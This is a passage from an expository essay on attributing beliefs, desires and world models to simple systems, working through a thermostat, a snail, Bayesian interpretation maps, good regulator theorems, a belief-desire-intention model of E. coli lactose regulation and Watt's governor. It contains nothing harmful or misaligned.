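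McCarthy's thermostat, which switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, has very few causal states. A reading of 18 followed by one of 20 leaves the heat on, while 22 followed by 20 leaves it off, so these two histories belong to different groups. A month of readings ending in 18 and then 20 belongs with the first history, because the earlier readings make no difference. Every history that includes a reading outside the middle range falls into one of these two groups.

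Any device with this policy must have at least two internal states, because it responds differently to a reading of 20 depending on whether the reading before it was 18 or 22. We can't tell from the policy whether the difference between those states lies in a bent strip of metal, a magnet or computer memory. Nor can we tell whether there are only two states. A thermostat that also counted how often it had switched, and never used the count, would have many more states but the same policy.

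A device that changes its internal state at random may have far more causal states than physical states. An observer who sees only its inputs and outputs may be unsure which physical state it is in, and the causal states then have to distinguish degrees of that uncertainty. The smallest set of states that predicts a system therefore does not always describe the simplest mechanism that could produce its behaviour.

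### Finding the state in the body

Treur defines a realiser of a posited state as another property, or combination of properties, that always occurs together with that state. For thirst, a physiologist might propose a high concentration of salt in the blood. The concentration rises when a rat goes without water, eats dry food or receives a dose of salt, so it is at least high when thirst is posited.

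The salt may rise at the right times without making the rat drink. A better test is to change the proposed state directly. In the early 1950s the physiologist Bengt Andersson injected small amounts of strong salt solution into the hypothalamus of goats, and the goats soon began to drink. They had not been short of water, so the experiment produced a local change in the brain without the history that normally causes it.

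To show that this state plays the role of thirst in Miller's diagram, an experimenter would need two further results. First, the injection should change all the measures in the same proportions as a day without water, so that an injected goat also works for water and tolerates quinine. Second, if the experimenter could hold the salt concentration steady while the goat went without water, the goat should not get thirsty. If it still drank more, something other than salt concentration must produce part of the effect. A record of what the goat received and did cannot replace these tests, and the same holds for a bacterium whose chemical states a modeller has labelled as desires.

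Even complete success would show only that thirst is a physical state that helps to cause drinking, not that this state represents water or anything else.

### Beliefs assigned to internal states

To use an interpretation map, we assume that we already know a system's internal states and how they change, then check whether we can consistently read those states as beliefs. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, a machine has a set of states *y*, a set of inputs *s*, and a rule for changing state after each input. The observer supplies some hypotheses *h* about the outside world and a model φ(*s* | *h*), which gives the probability of each input if a hypothesis is true. The interpretation map ψ assigns to each state a probability ψ(*h* | *y*) for each hypothesis.

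The map is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Whenever the machine can go from state *y* to state *y*′ after input *s*, we must have

ψ(*h* | *y*′) = ψ(*h* | *y*) · φ(*s* | *h*) / Σ ψ(*g* | *y*) · φ(*s* | *g*),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses *g*. (A more general version lets the outside world change between inputs.) The left side is the belief that the map assigns to the new state, and the right side is the belief that someone with the old belief should adopt after the input.

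Imagine a snail that each second either feels a vibration or doesn't. Its only internal state is a number *k*, which starts at 0, goes up by one for each vibration and goes down by one for each quiet second. An observer proposes two hypotheses. If a bird is nearby, the ground vibrates in 75% of seconds, and if not, it vibrates in 25%. Starting from even odds, each vibration multiplies the odds of a bird by 3 and each quiet second divides them by 3. The map should therefore assign to state *k* the belief

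ψ(bird | *k*) = 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ).

This gives 0.5 at *k* = 0, 0.75 at *k* = 1 and 0.9 at *k* = 2. If the snail feels another vibration at *k* = 1, Bayes' theorem gives (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, the belief assigned to *k* = 2. The snail only counts, but the belief assigned to its count changes exactly as a careful reasoner's confidence would. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* uses the same counter without the snail, although the formula printed there has a slip that makes the two probabilities add up to ½ instead of 1.

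The map isn't unique. If the observer supposes that the ground vibrates in 90% of seconds with a bird nearby and 10% without, each vibration multiplies the odds by 9. The belief is then 0.9 at *k* = 1 and about 0.99 at *k* = 2, and these beliefs also follow Bayes' theorem at every step. Nothing about the snail determines whether one extra vibration makes it fairly confident or very confident. The observer could also start from different odds, or choose a hypothesis unrelated to vibrations, such as whether a coin in the next room shows heads. The belief about the coin is 0.5 in every state, which is consistent but trivial.

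The condition does rule out some readings. Suppose an observer says that this snail is estimating what share of seconds have vibrations, and allows every share from 0 to 1. After one vibration and one quiet second, *k* is back at 0, so the snail's beliefs must be what they were at the start. But this evidence multiplies the weight of each possible share *h* by *h*(1 − *h*), which favours shares near ½. The beliefs return to their starting point only if *h*(1 − *h*) is the same for every share the observer allows. The observer can therefore allow at most two shares, which must add up to 100%, such as 75% and 25%, or 90% and 10%.

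A second snail stores the number of vibrations and the number of quiet seconds separately, so it can have an opinion about the share of seconds with a vibration. If the observer starts by treating all shares as equally likely, then after *v* vibrations and *q* quiet seconds the snail should expect another vibration with probability (*v* + 1) / (*v* + *q* + 2). But the observer can also subtract one count from the other, which gives 2 after 80 vibrations and 78 quiet seconds, and interpret this snail just like the first.

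On the first reading, this snail expects a vibration in the next second with probability 81/160, or about 0.51. On the second, it is 90% sure that a bird is nearby, so it expects a vibration with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Both sets of beliefs pass the test, which only requires the beliefs in each set to be consistent with each other. The test doesn't compare them with the actual frequency of vibrations, so it allows 0.7 even though anyone who had counted 80 vibrations in 158 seconds would find that absurd.

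Examining internal states thus allows more attributions. If both snails withdraw into their shells whenever vibrations lead by two, they have the same policy, and no experiment on their behaviour can tell them apart. Someone who opens them up can attribute beliefs to the second snail that the first could not have. Opening them up provides more information about the snails, but it doesn't settle what either of them believes.

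### Noise and surprise

Consistency is so strict a requirement that a little noise can rule out all but trivial maps from states to beliefs. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and, whatever its current state and input, some chance of ending up in any of them. Bayes' theorem prescribes one new belief after each input, and since the machine might end up in any state, every state must carry that belief. The size of the chance doesn't matter, because consistency depends only on which changes are possible. A nervous system with a one in a billion chance of jumping between any two of its states would therefore have no beliefs that respond to evidence. The obvious remedy is to accept approximately correct updating, but then someone has to decide how much error to allow, and Dennett thought nobody could do that in a principled way.

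The condition lets the machine move to any state after an input to which the attributed beliefs give zero probability, because Bayes' theorem prescribes nothing in that case. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* gives the example of a machine with one uncertain state and two states of complete certainty. When an input contradicts its certainty, the machine may change its beliefs or remain certain of what has just proved false, and either response is consistent with the condition. Little that the machine does could therefore contradict an observer who attributes certainties to it. The paper suggests that one could tighten the definition, for example by requiring sensible beliefs even after an impossible input.

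### Adding a goal

So far, the snail has beliefs but no goals. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended interpretation maps to goals and actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard way to describe a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world. It specifies hidden states, how actions change them, what the agent observes, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. The best policy maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

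Biehl and Virgo allow an observer to interpret a machine as solving such a problem only if the beliefs assigned to its states update correctly, taking account of the machine's own actions, and the machine takes the best action in every state given the belief assigned to that state. The rewards and hidden states are part of the interpretation and don't have to exist physically, and the machine never receives the rewards.

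Suppose our first snail withdraws into its shell when *k* is 2 or more and stays out otherwise. We can say that it loses 10 units a second by staying out when a bird is near and nothing when there is no bird. If it withdraws, it loses 8 units a second because it can't feed. Withdrawing affects neither the bird nor the vibrations, so the best action is the one with the smaller expected loss now. Under the other map, the same behaviour is best if the snail loses 9.5 units a second by withdrawing.

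| State *k* | Belief in bird (75% and 25%) | Loss if out | Loss if withdrawn | Belief in bird (90% and 10%) | Loss if out | Loss if withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 8 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

The snail may be moderately worried and moderately keen to eat, or very worried and very keen to eat. In both cases it should stay out at *k* = 1 and withdraw at *k* = 2. An observer who knows every internal state and every rule for changing it still cannot choose between these descriptions, for much the same reason that choices alone cannot separate probabilities from utilities in Savage's theory.

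Biehl and Virgo contrast their test with Dennett's, which is whether attributing beliefs and goals improves predictions. They assume that we can already predict the machine from its physical rules, and ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with those rules. This makes the attribution exact but removes Dennett's reason for making it. Their definition of belief updating even applies to a machine that has no outputs and so influences nothing. An observer may still interpret its internal states as actions that influence the hidden world.

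### What a regulator has to contain

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that bears on whether a machine needs knowledge of its world to do its job well. The theorem is weaker than the paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." It covers only good regulators that Conant and Ashby described as not unnecessarily complex. It also counts any fixed rule from situations to actions as a model, even one that prescribes the same action everywhere.

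Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a result that covers every good regulator but uses a different notion of a model. They assume that time is discrete and that the agent and its environment both change deterministically. The observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called a regulating set, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

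For example, suppose the thermostat's room warms by one degree per step when the heat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off, and success means a temperature from 19 to 21. If the heat is on at 20, the room reaches 21 and the thermostat switches off. The room then cools to 20 and then 19, where the thermostat switches on again, and the next step brings the room back to 20 with the heat on. The thermostat and room cycle forever through on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

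This set gives a belief for each state of the thermostat. When the heat is on, it believes that the room is at 19 or 20, and when the heat is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. Each belief is a set of possible temperatures without probabilities. The beliefs change correctly, because someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it would expect 20 or 21, and the new reading would show which it was. The thermostat then forgets part of what it has learned and keeps only the pair of temperatures that goes with its new state. Virgo and colleagues allow this forgetting as long as the agent never rules out a temperature that its evidence leaves open.

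They prove that every good regulator has such a reading, and that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set in another form, so the pair never leaves the set if and only if the beliefs update consistently.

The observer's choices affect the result here too. If success means any temperature from 15 to 25, the same four combinations can serve as a regulating set, but so can a larger set that allows the heat to be on from 15 to 20 and off from 20 to 25. If the observer chooses the larger set, a thermostat with its heat on believes only that the room is from 15 to 20.

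A doorstop has a model by this standard. It has a single state, so its belief about the door never changes, though that belief may be complicated. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial. They contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects one by one, and whose internal states would have to change with the evidence. The theorem covers both cases, so the fact that a system regulates well gives us no reason to expect anything like a model inside it. Virgo and colleagues likewise conclude that designers may be able to build a good regulator without first building a model. The environment in the interpretation also does not have to be the real one, since the theorem applies to any environment in which the system would succeed.

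### Competence at many goals

A system that can pursue many different goals on request must carry more information than one with a single job, such as a doorstop. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent takes a goal as input and follows a policy that depends on that goal. They show that anyone who can give the agent enough goals and observe its choices can work out how the environment responds to its actions.

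A robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: by pressing a red button and then getting at most six openings in ten pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then getting more than six. The chance of more than six is about 0.65, so the robot should press blue. If we change the dividing line to seven, the chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so it should press red. From these two presses we can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. The robot has to choose a button before it pushes the door, so it can't test the door first.

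Richens and colleagues make several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules don't change over time. The agent doesn't randomise. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. We can then estimate the probability P of any outcome of any action with an error of at most

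√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with *n* = 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the robot is perfect and at most 0.092 if it does only half as well as possible. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.0045, so the robot might act as though the outcome never happens.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that optimise only for the next step. Such an agent has to choose the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is, so even a perfect policy places no useful limit on any of the environment's probabilities. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. They could still recover the environment's probabilities from these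 agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions and simplified the goals. Suppose we let an optimal robot that doesn't randomise choose between aiming for three openings in three pushes and aiming for one failure in one push. It should choose the openings, because 0.7³ = 0.343 is more than 0.3. If we change the first goal to four openings in four pushes, it should choose the failure, because 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 is less than 0.3. From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of an opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

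The result also holds for agents that randomise, but only if δ is below ½. A robot that chose its button by tossing a fair coin would do at least half as well as the best policy on each either-or goal, but an observer could learn nothing from its choices.

Under the other extension, which looks more surprising, an optimal agent must reveal the environment's probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random and succeed without ever knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world. So what we can recover depends partly on the language we set the goals in.

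Richens and colleagues assume that we know the agent's goal, and they infer the environment from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, and neither method infers both from behaviour alone. The probabilities in Savage's theorem describe what an agent acts as if it believes, whether true or false. Those that Richens and colleagues recover describe the actual environment, and we can recover them only because the agent succeeds in it. They add that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we assume only that the agent does well by that model, but this already assumes that the agent has one.

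They call what they find a world model and are careful about what this means. They show that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. A robot that looked up its response to every goal and history in a huge table would pass, even though no entry would contain the number 0.7. We would get that number by comparing many entries. The model is therefore a property of the policy, but it limits what mechanism the agent can have, because no mechanism can produce those choices unless something about it depends, directly or indirectly, on how the door behaves.

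To find a part that represents the door, we would have to examine the mechanism. Richens and colleagues compare their method with research that looks for such parts in neural networks. Researchers learn a map from the activity inside a network to states of the world, such as the positions of pieces in a game, then alter the activity and check whether the network acts as though the world had changed. Altering the activity resembles injecting salt into a goat's brain. This research can provide evidence that behaviour can't, including evidence of knowledge in a system that plans too badly to use it. But a flexible enough map may itself supply the structure that researchers think they have found in the network.

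## Simulating beliefs and desires over time in a bacterium

Anyone looking for beliefs or goals inside a neural network first has to find out what its parts do. Biologists worked this out decades ago for many parts of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Computer scientists Catholijn Jonker, Jan Treur and Wouter Wijngaards and biochemists Jacky Snoep and Hans Westerhoff used this knowledge to link beliefs, desires and intentions to particular molecules. They then simulated how these states come and go as the bacterium's food changes.

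Under the definitions based on interaction histories, an animal could act on an intention a second later or a year later. To simulate the animal, the modeller must specify when the intention begins, how long it lasts and what follows. The simulation produces a time course that we can compare with measurements, so the attribution can now also fail on timing, for example if the right states occur in the right order but twenty minutes late. *Temporal Modelling of Intentional Dynamics* (Jonker, Treur and Wijngaards, 2001) describes software that simulates mental states in this way for agents in general.

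### The leads-to relation

Let α and β be statements about a system at a given moment, such as "the cell detects lactose". The leads-to relation connects them with four numbers: a minimum delay *e*, a maximum delay *f*, a required duration *g* and a resulting duration *h*. It holds if, for every time *t*,

whenever α holds from *t* − *g* to *t*, there is a delay *d* with *e* ≤ *d* ≤ *f* such that β holds from *t* + *d* to *t* + *d* + *h*.

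A stairwell light that comes on once someone has held the button for a second, and then stays on for 90 seconds, has the parameters (0, 0, 1, 90). If someone holds the button down from 0 to 10 seconds, the rule applies at every moment from 1 to 10 seconds, because the button has been down for the whole preceding second. Each time the rule applies, it keeps the light on for the next 90 seconds, so the light is on from 1 to 100 seconds.

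The relation only gives a sufficient condition for β. The light could stay on all night without breaking the rule, so to run a simulation, a modeller also has to assume that a state is off unless some rule turns it on. If the minimum and maximum delays differ, the modeller also has to pick a value between them. In *LEADSTO*, Bosse, Jonker and colleagues built a general simulation language on the relation. The language handles quantities as well as states that are on or off.

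### Desires made of DNA

*E. coli* can live on glucose or lactose but grows faster on glucose. To use lactose, it needs a protein that brings the sugar into the cell and an enzyme that splits it. It makes large amounts of these proteins only when lactose is available and glucose isn't. When lactose enters the cell, some of it turns into a related sugar called allolactose, which removes a repressor protein that was blocking the genes for these proteins. A shortage of glucose raises the level of a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, which helps the cell copy the genes into messenger RNA (mRNA), from which it builds the proteins.

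Jonker, Snoep and colleagues (2002), in *Putting intentions into cell biochemistry*, were struck by how simple the result of all this chemistry is. Thousands of reactions affect one another, and calculating them all takes enormous effort, but the outcome is often just a "decision" to switch a whole pathway on or off. They therefore described the cell in the way that researchers in artificial intelligence describe an agent that deliberates. The main correspondences are:

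| In the cell | Attributed state |
|---|---|
| DNA that carries the genes for a pathway | Desire |
| mRNA copied from those genes | Intention |
| Active enzyme | Readiness for action |
| Flux, the flow of material through the pathway | Action |

These distinctions vary slightly between papers. Beliefs concern the food supply. If a bacterium wants to import lactose and believes that lactose is present and glucose is absent, it forms the intention to import lactose.

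The 2002 model is a program written in Prolog, a logic-programming language. Its user describes the food in qualitative terms, and the program works out which pathways the bacterium will have. This saves tedious reasoning when there are many nutrients, since ten nutrients, each present or absent, give 1024 combinations. But the program covers only steady states, so it shows which pathways a cell ends up with and not when they appear. In their 2008 paper, Jonker and colleagues added time and simulated how *E. coli* responds to changes in glucose, lactose and oxygen.

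### Twenty-one seconds without glucose

Two of the rules concern lactose import. The rule for preparing it has parameters (60, 60, 1, 40), in seconds. If the bacterium has had the desire and both beliefs for one second, it starts preparing exactly 60 seconds later and continues for 40 seconds. The rule for performing the import has parameters (0, 0, 60, 600). If preparation has lasted 60 seconds, the bacterium immediately forms the intention to import lactose and keeps it for 600 seconds.

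The following timings are derived from these numbers and the definition of leads-to, not measured. Suppose lactose is always present, the bacterium detects changes at once, and glucose disappears at time 0 and returns after *D* seconds. The preparation rule first applies at 1 second and last applies at *D* seconds. The bacterium is therefore preparing from 61 seconds until *D* + 100 seconds, a total of *D* + 39 seconds. The performance rule requires 60 seconds of preparation, so *D* must be at least 21.

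The shortest absence that works gives this timeline:

| Time in seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Glucose disappears |
| 21 | Glucose returns |
| 61 | Preparation begins |
| 121 | Preparation ends and the bacterium begins to intend import |
| 721 | The bacterium stops intending import |

If glucose is absent for longer, the intention still begins at 121 seconds and ends 700 seconds after the glucose returns. An absence of 20 seconds has no effect, because preparation stops one second too soon.

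The 21-second requirement applies only to a single unbroken absence. Suppose glucose disappears twice, for one second each time, and the two gaps start 20 seconds apart. The first gap produces preparation from 61 to 101 seconds and the second from 81 to 121. Together they give the 60 seconds required, so two seconds without glucose have the same effect as 21. Any spacing from 20 to 40 seconds works. This would be hard to guess from the words "belief" and "intention". A biologist could in principle test it, although switching glucose on and off that fast would be difficult.

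The example of two short gaps also bears on whether timing requires internal states. We could leave out preparation and connect the food directly to the import, using a single rule with parameters (100, 100, 21, 600). For any unbroken absence of glucose, this rule gives the same result as the two rules. But it doesn't predict import after two one-second gaps, because glucose is never absent for 21 seconds at a stretch. So an observer could have timed attributions that mention only inputs and outputs, though the rule would have to be more complicated if the bacterium does respond to short gaps. Jonker and colleagues had a further reason to commit to internal states, which was to connect the attributed states to chemistry.

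The choice of label also affects when the bacterium acquires its intention. It seems natural to treat preparation as the presence of short-lived mRNA and performance as the presence of the longer-lived import protein. The bacterium then has an intention from 61 seconds if mRNA is the intention, as in the table of correspondences, but only from 121 seconds if we count just the intention to perform import. No experiment could settle which is right, because the chemistry is the same at every moment under both descriptions.

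### Comparison with living bacteria

Jonker and colleagues demonstrated the 2002 model on two well-known phenomena: catabolite repression, in which glucose keeps the pathways for other sugars switched off, and substrate induction, in which a sugar switches on its own pathway. The model reproduces both, which shows that the vocabulary of beliefs and desires can express how the cell is regulated. This is weaker evidence that the attributions are good, because the modellers knew about both phenomena when they wrote the rules.

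A harder test would compare the simulation with measured times. Kremling and colleagues (2018) show a typical growth curve of about seven hours for *E. coli* on a mixture of glucose and lactose. The bacteria grow fast until they use up the glucose, then switch to lactose and grow more slowly. Two minutes is a plausible delay before the first new proteins appear in a cell, but a culture can take much longer to resume growth. To be compared with the curve, the simulation would also have to include how much protein a cell needs and how growth depends on it.

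We might not learn much about the mechanism even from a good match. Kremling and colleagues built a family of models around a core of only four substances inside the cell, and every model reproduced growth in two stages. The models differ in how they work, so we cannot use the growth curve alone to choose between them.

Individual cells also vary more than fixed delays allow. In 1957, Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found that when *E. coli* receives a low dose of an inducer (a substance that switches on the lactose genes), each cell switches on almost completely at an unpredictable moment. A culture's enzyme level rises smoothly mostly because more cells have switched on. The import protein brings in more inducer, which leads the cell to make more import protein, so a chance event can start the process. In 2008, Sunney Xie's laboratory at Harvard traced the switch to rare occasions when the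 repressor comes off the DNA completely. If the minimum and maximum delays are both 60 seconds, every cell in the simulation acts at the same time. A wider range would help, but it wouldn't specify how probable each delay is.

Novick and Weiner also found that in a weaker solution of inducer, cells that had already switched on stayed on, while cells that had never switched on stayed off, even though both groups had the same genes and surroundings. A model that attributes beliefs can describe this by saying that the cells learned different things from their past, but it has to add a state that lasts much longer than ten minutes.

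### A desire that never goes away

The bacterium always has its DNA, so if its DNA is the desire, the bacterium always wants to import lactose. The desire then seems to explain nothing. If the bacterium always wants lactose, the rule "if the bacterium wants lactose, believes lactose is present and believes glucose is absent, then it prepares to import lactose" gives the same predictions without its first condition.

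But the desire can explain differences between bacteria. Most strains of *Salmonella* lack the lactose genes, so the model attributes no desire for lactose to them and correctly predicts that they won't start importing it, whatever food is around. The same is true of an *E. coli* mutant that has lost the genes. We often explain an event by a condition that was there all along. For example, we might say that one barn burned and another didn't because only the first was made of wood.

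But a bacterium without the genes seems unable to use lactose, which isn't the same as not wanting it. A person who can't swim may still want to cross a river. In ordinary explanations, we can separate desire from ability because desires combine with many different abilities and beliefs, so the person may look for a bridge. When the bacterium lacks the pathway, the attributed desire for lactose doesn't lead it to try anything else, so "ability" would describe the DNA at least as well as "desire".

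We would normally say that *E. coli* prefers glucose to lactose. The model's import rules represent this preference as a requirement that glucose be absent, which is a condition for acting on the desire rather than a measure of any desire's strength. The model does not compare how good the two sugars are, so if a third became available, the rules would not cover it until the modeller added another. An observer who took Dennett's intentional stance could instead ask which sugar would be best for the bacterium and predict that it would use that one.

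Biologists have made predictions of roughly that kind. In 2005, Erez Dekel and Uri Alon measured how much making the lactose proteins slows the growth of *E. coli*, and how much the proteins speed it up at different levels of lactose. They calculated the amount of protein that would give the fastest growth at each level, then let bacteria evolve at different levels for several hundred generations. The bacteria came to produce about the predicted amounts. Assuming that behaviour serves a purpose yielded a new prediction here, but the prediction was about evolution. A single cell doesn't work out how much protein would be best, just as Kenton and colleagues' thermostat wouldn't redesign itself for a different heater.

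### Renaming the chemistry

The words "desire", "intention" and "belief" are worth using in the model only if they help someone predict or understand something they would otherwise miss. A critic could object that replacing them with "X", "Y" and "Z" throughout would leave the simulation's output exactly the same. That by itself does little to show that the words are unnecessary, because we could also replace the word "force" in a simulation of the planets without changing its output.

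Jonker and colleagues argue that leaving out some details of the pathways lets the model explain the cell in nearly intuitive terms "without losing veracity", because precise biochemical relations underlie each belief, desire and intention. A reader who knows nothing about repressors can still follow why a cell surrounded by lactose doesn't use it.

The case for leaving out detail is good, but it doesn't favour mental terms in particular. Franke, Theis and Klamt modelled the same lactose genes with variables that are either on or off, then refined them into variables with several levels and finally into differential equations. Their simplest model leaves out as much chemistry as the model with beliefs and desires, and there is a clear way to restore the full detail. Jonker, Snoep and colleagues (2010), in *The Living Cell as a Multi-Agent Organisation*, later modelled the cell as an organisation,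 like a tiny factory with its own divisions. If the cell is equally easy to understand as a deliberating agent and as a factory, the convenience of either description is no evidence that it is literally true.

Calculation is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2002. In 2020, Markus Covert's group at Stanford published a simulation of *E. coli* that covers more than 1200 genes with over 10,000 equations. Nobody can keep 10,000 equations in mind, so a simpler description still helps us understand the bacterium, but we no longer need one to make predictions.

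Connecting the mental labels to molecules lets experimenters interfere with each state separately. The antibiotic rifampicin stops bacteria from starting new mRNA, so a treated cell should have the desire and the beliefs without the intention. Chloramphenicol stops them from building proteins, so the cell should have the intention but never become ready to act. The synthetic compound IPTG removes the repressor as allolactose does, but the cell can't digest it. In the model's terms, IPTG gives the bacterium a false belief that lactose is present, and the cell makes proteins it can't use. These results show that the labelled states help cause the behaviour.

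The connection also creates a problem, since somebody has to choose the right molecule. Glucose partly blocks the protein that imports lactose, so a cell surrounded by both sugars takes in little lactose and forms little allolactose. If allolactose is the belief that lactose is present, the cell ignores the lactose because it lacks that belief. If we attribute the belief on the basis of what is outside the cell, the cell believes lactose is present but prefers glucose. Both accounts fit its growth equally well. The chemistry favours the first only if we have already agreed that a belief about lactose has to be a state inside the cell that lactose produces.

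None of this shows that the bacterium has an internal goal structure. The DNA is a stored text that helps to cause lactose import, but it encodes proteins, not the aim of importing lactose. The bacterium resembles the chess program that executes the instruction to deploy its queen without representing that instruction as a goal. The philosopher Fred Adams would go further and deny that such an organism has any cognition, because he reserves cognition for systems whose states have conceptual content. Sims, who thinks biologists can usefully look for cognition even in organisms without nerves, criticises this argument but agrees that intentionality (being about something) is the mark of cognition.

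### A steam engine without a plan

Some cognitive scientists would give up the labels altogether. Their best-known example, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder introduced in 1995, is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. An engineer today might use a computer that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. Watt used two weighted arms on a spindle turned by the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

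We can describe Watt's governor with an equation for the angle of the arms. At a steady speed, an arm of length *l* on a spindle turning at Ω radians a second hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39 degrees at 48 turns a minute and about 50 degrees at 53. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed. But if the engine suddenly speeds up from 48 turns to 53, the arms are still at 39 degrees for a moment, and by the time they have risen, the valve has begun to slow the engine down. The speed and the angle continually change each other. Van Gelder argued that "representation" is too simple a word for this relationship and that the differential equations describe it better.

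The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it in place of the speed. Van Gelder and Bechtel agree about how the governor works, so they seem to disagree mainly about what a representation is. In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Chris Eliasmith objects that van Gelder never makes clear how the governor is supposed to be like a human mind. The objection is fair, since van Gelder uses the governor to argue about human minds. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), van Gelder summarized his general claim as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as a hypothesis that evidence has yet to settle.

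The governor is a more serious problem for the bacterium model than for the intentional stance. An observer can still say that the governor acts as if it wanted the engine to run at a certain speed, and can predict from this that it will let in more steam when someone adds a heavy load. The equation is compatible with that prediction, but it challenges the claim that one separate part of the governor is the belief and another is the intention. Jonker and colleagues make this kind of claim about mRNA.

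### Circles and diamonds

Randall Beer's simulated agents show how difficult it can be to say when an agent has a particular mental state. In his 2003 work, circles and diamonds fall towards an agent that must move left and right to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Its "nervous system" is a network of 14 simulated neurons. Beer used artificial evolution to set their connections, so nobody designed a part to recognise shapes.

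The successful agent first moves underneath the object, whatever its shape, and then scans it by moving back and forth. It stays under a circle and eventually moves away from a diamond. To find out when it decides, Beer switched the shape of the object as it fell. After an early switch, the agent treated the object according to its new shape, and after a late one, according to its old shape. For switch times in between, its behaviour changed gradually, so there was no single moment at which it decided.

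A leads-to model of this agent would have to specify when the belief "this is a circle" begins. We could pick a threshold, perhaps the time after which a switch no longer makes the agent move away in most trials. The resulting rule might predict the agent's movements quite well, but the belief would start sharply only because we chose a threshold. A modeller has a better reason to use on/off states for a cell that suddenly switches on its lactose genes.

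Beer explained the agent's behaviour by describing the agent, its body and the falling object with one system of equations. The equations show in detail how the scanning works, but they are much harder to use than the description "it catches circles". An observer who wants to predict where the agent will be when the object lands would do better to look at the object's shape.

### What a state is about

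Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, keeps the notion of content but explains it differently. On his view, an internal state has content because it indicates what the organism could do next and what would result, not because it corresponds to whatever in the world produced it. When a frog's visual system enters a certain state, that state indicates that flicking the tongue will lead to eating. The state presupposes surroundings in which this would happen, but it doesn't describe them. If the frog flicks its tongue and gets a pebble, it can detect the error itself. Jonker and colleagues drew on Bickhard's account of such states when they developed their definitions over traces.

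An internal state of *E. coli* can prepare it for a later interaction. As the bacterium passes through the gut, it usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Amir Mitchell and colleagues found in 2009 that lactose switches on some of the genes for using maltose in advance. This response had largely disappeared in bacteria that had evolved in the laboratory for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose. The state that lactose produces was useful because of what the bacterium would soon be able to do, so a list of what it had detected doesn't fully explain the state.

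Bickhard, however, would want the organism to be able to detect its own error. When IPTG causes the bacterium to produce useless proteins, it keeps making them as long as the compound is there, and nothing in the cell registers that the expected food never came. An observer can call this state a false belief, but by Bickhard's standard the bacterium may not have made much of a mistake.

Bosse, Jonker and Treur (2004), in *Representational content and the reciprocal interplay of agent and environment*, used a similar approach for agents that continually affect and are affected by their surroundings. They argue that to determine what such an agent's internal state is about, we have to specify a pattern of past and future interactions rather than ask what the state occurs together with. They wrote such patterns as formal statements, checked them automatically on simulation traces, and proved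 that they follow from the rules for individual steps. A journal version, *Representation for Reciprocal Agent-Environment Interaction* (2009), makes the same argument.

The lactose rules show why this approach is attractive. If glucose is absent just long enough to make the bacterium intend to import lactose, it still has that intention at 400 seconds. By then, glucose has been back for more than six minutes, and the bacterium and its neighbours may have eaten all the lactose, so the intention can persist when neither of the conditions that produced it still holds. We can still relate the intention to the past, when glucose was absent for at least 21 seconds while lactose was present, and to the future, when lactose will flow into the cell if any is left.

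An exact statement about the past must also cover every other history that produces the same state, including two one-second absences of glucose that begin 20 to 40 seconds apart and longer series of short gaps. Someone who says that the bacterium "thinks the glucose has gone" doesn't mean to include two brief interruptions, but they are part of what the state indicates under these rules.

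## Objections that behaviour is not enough

We naturally worry that a person may secretly want something other than what their behaviour suggests, though we don't have this worry about a bacterium. Philosophers have developed this worry by imagining beings whose minds never show in their behaviour, and beings that behave normally but have no mind.

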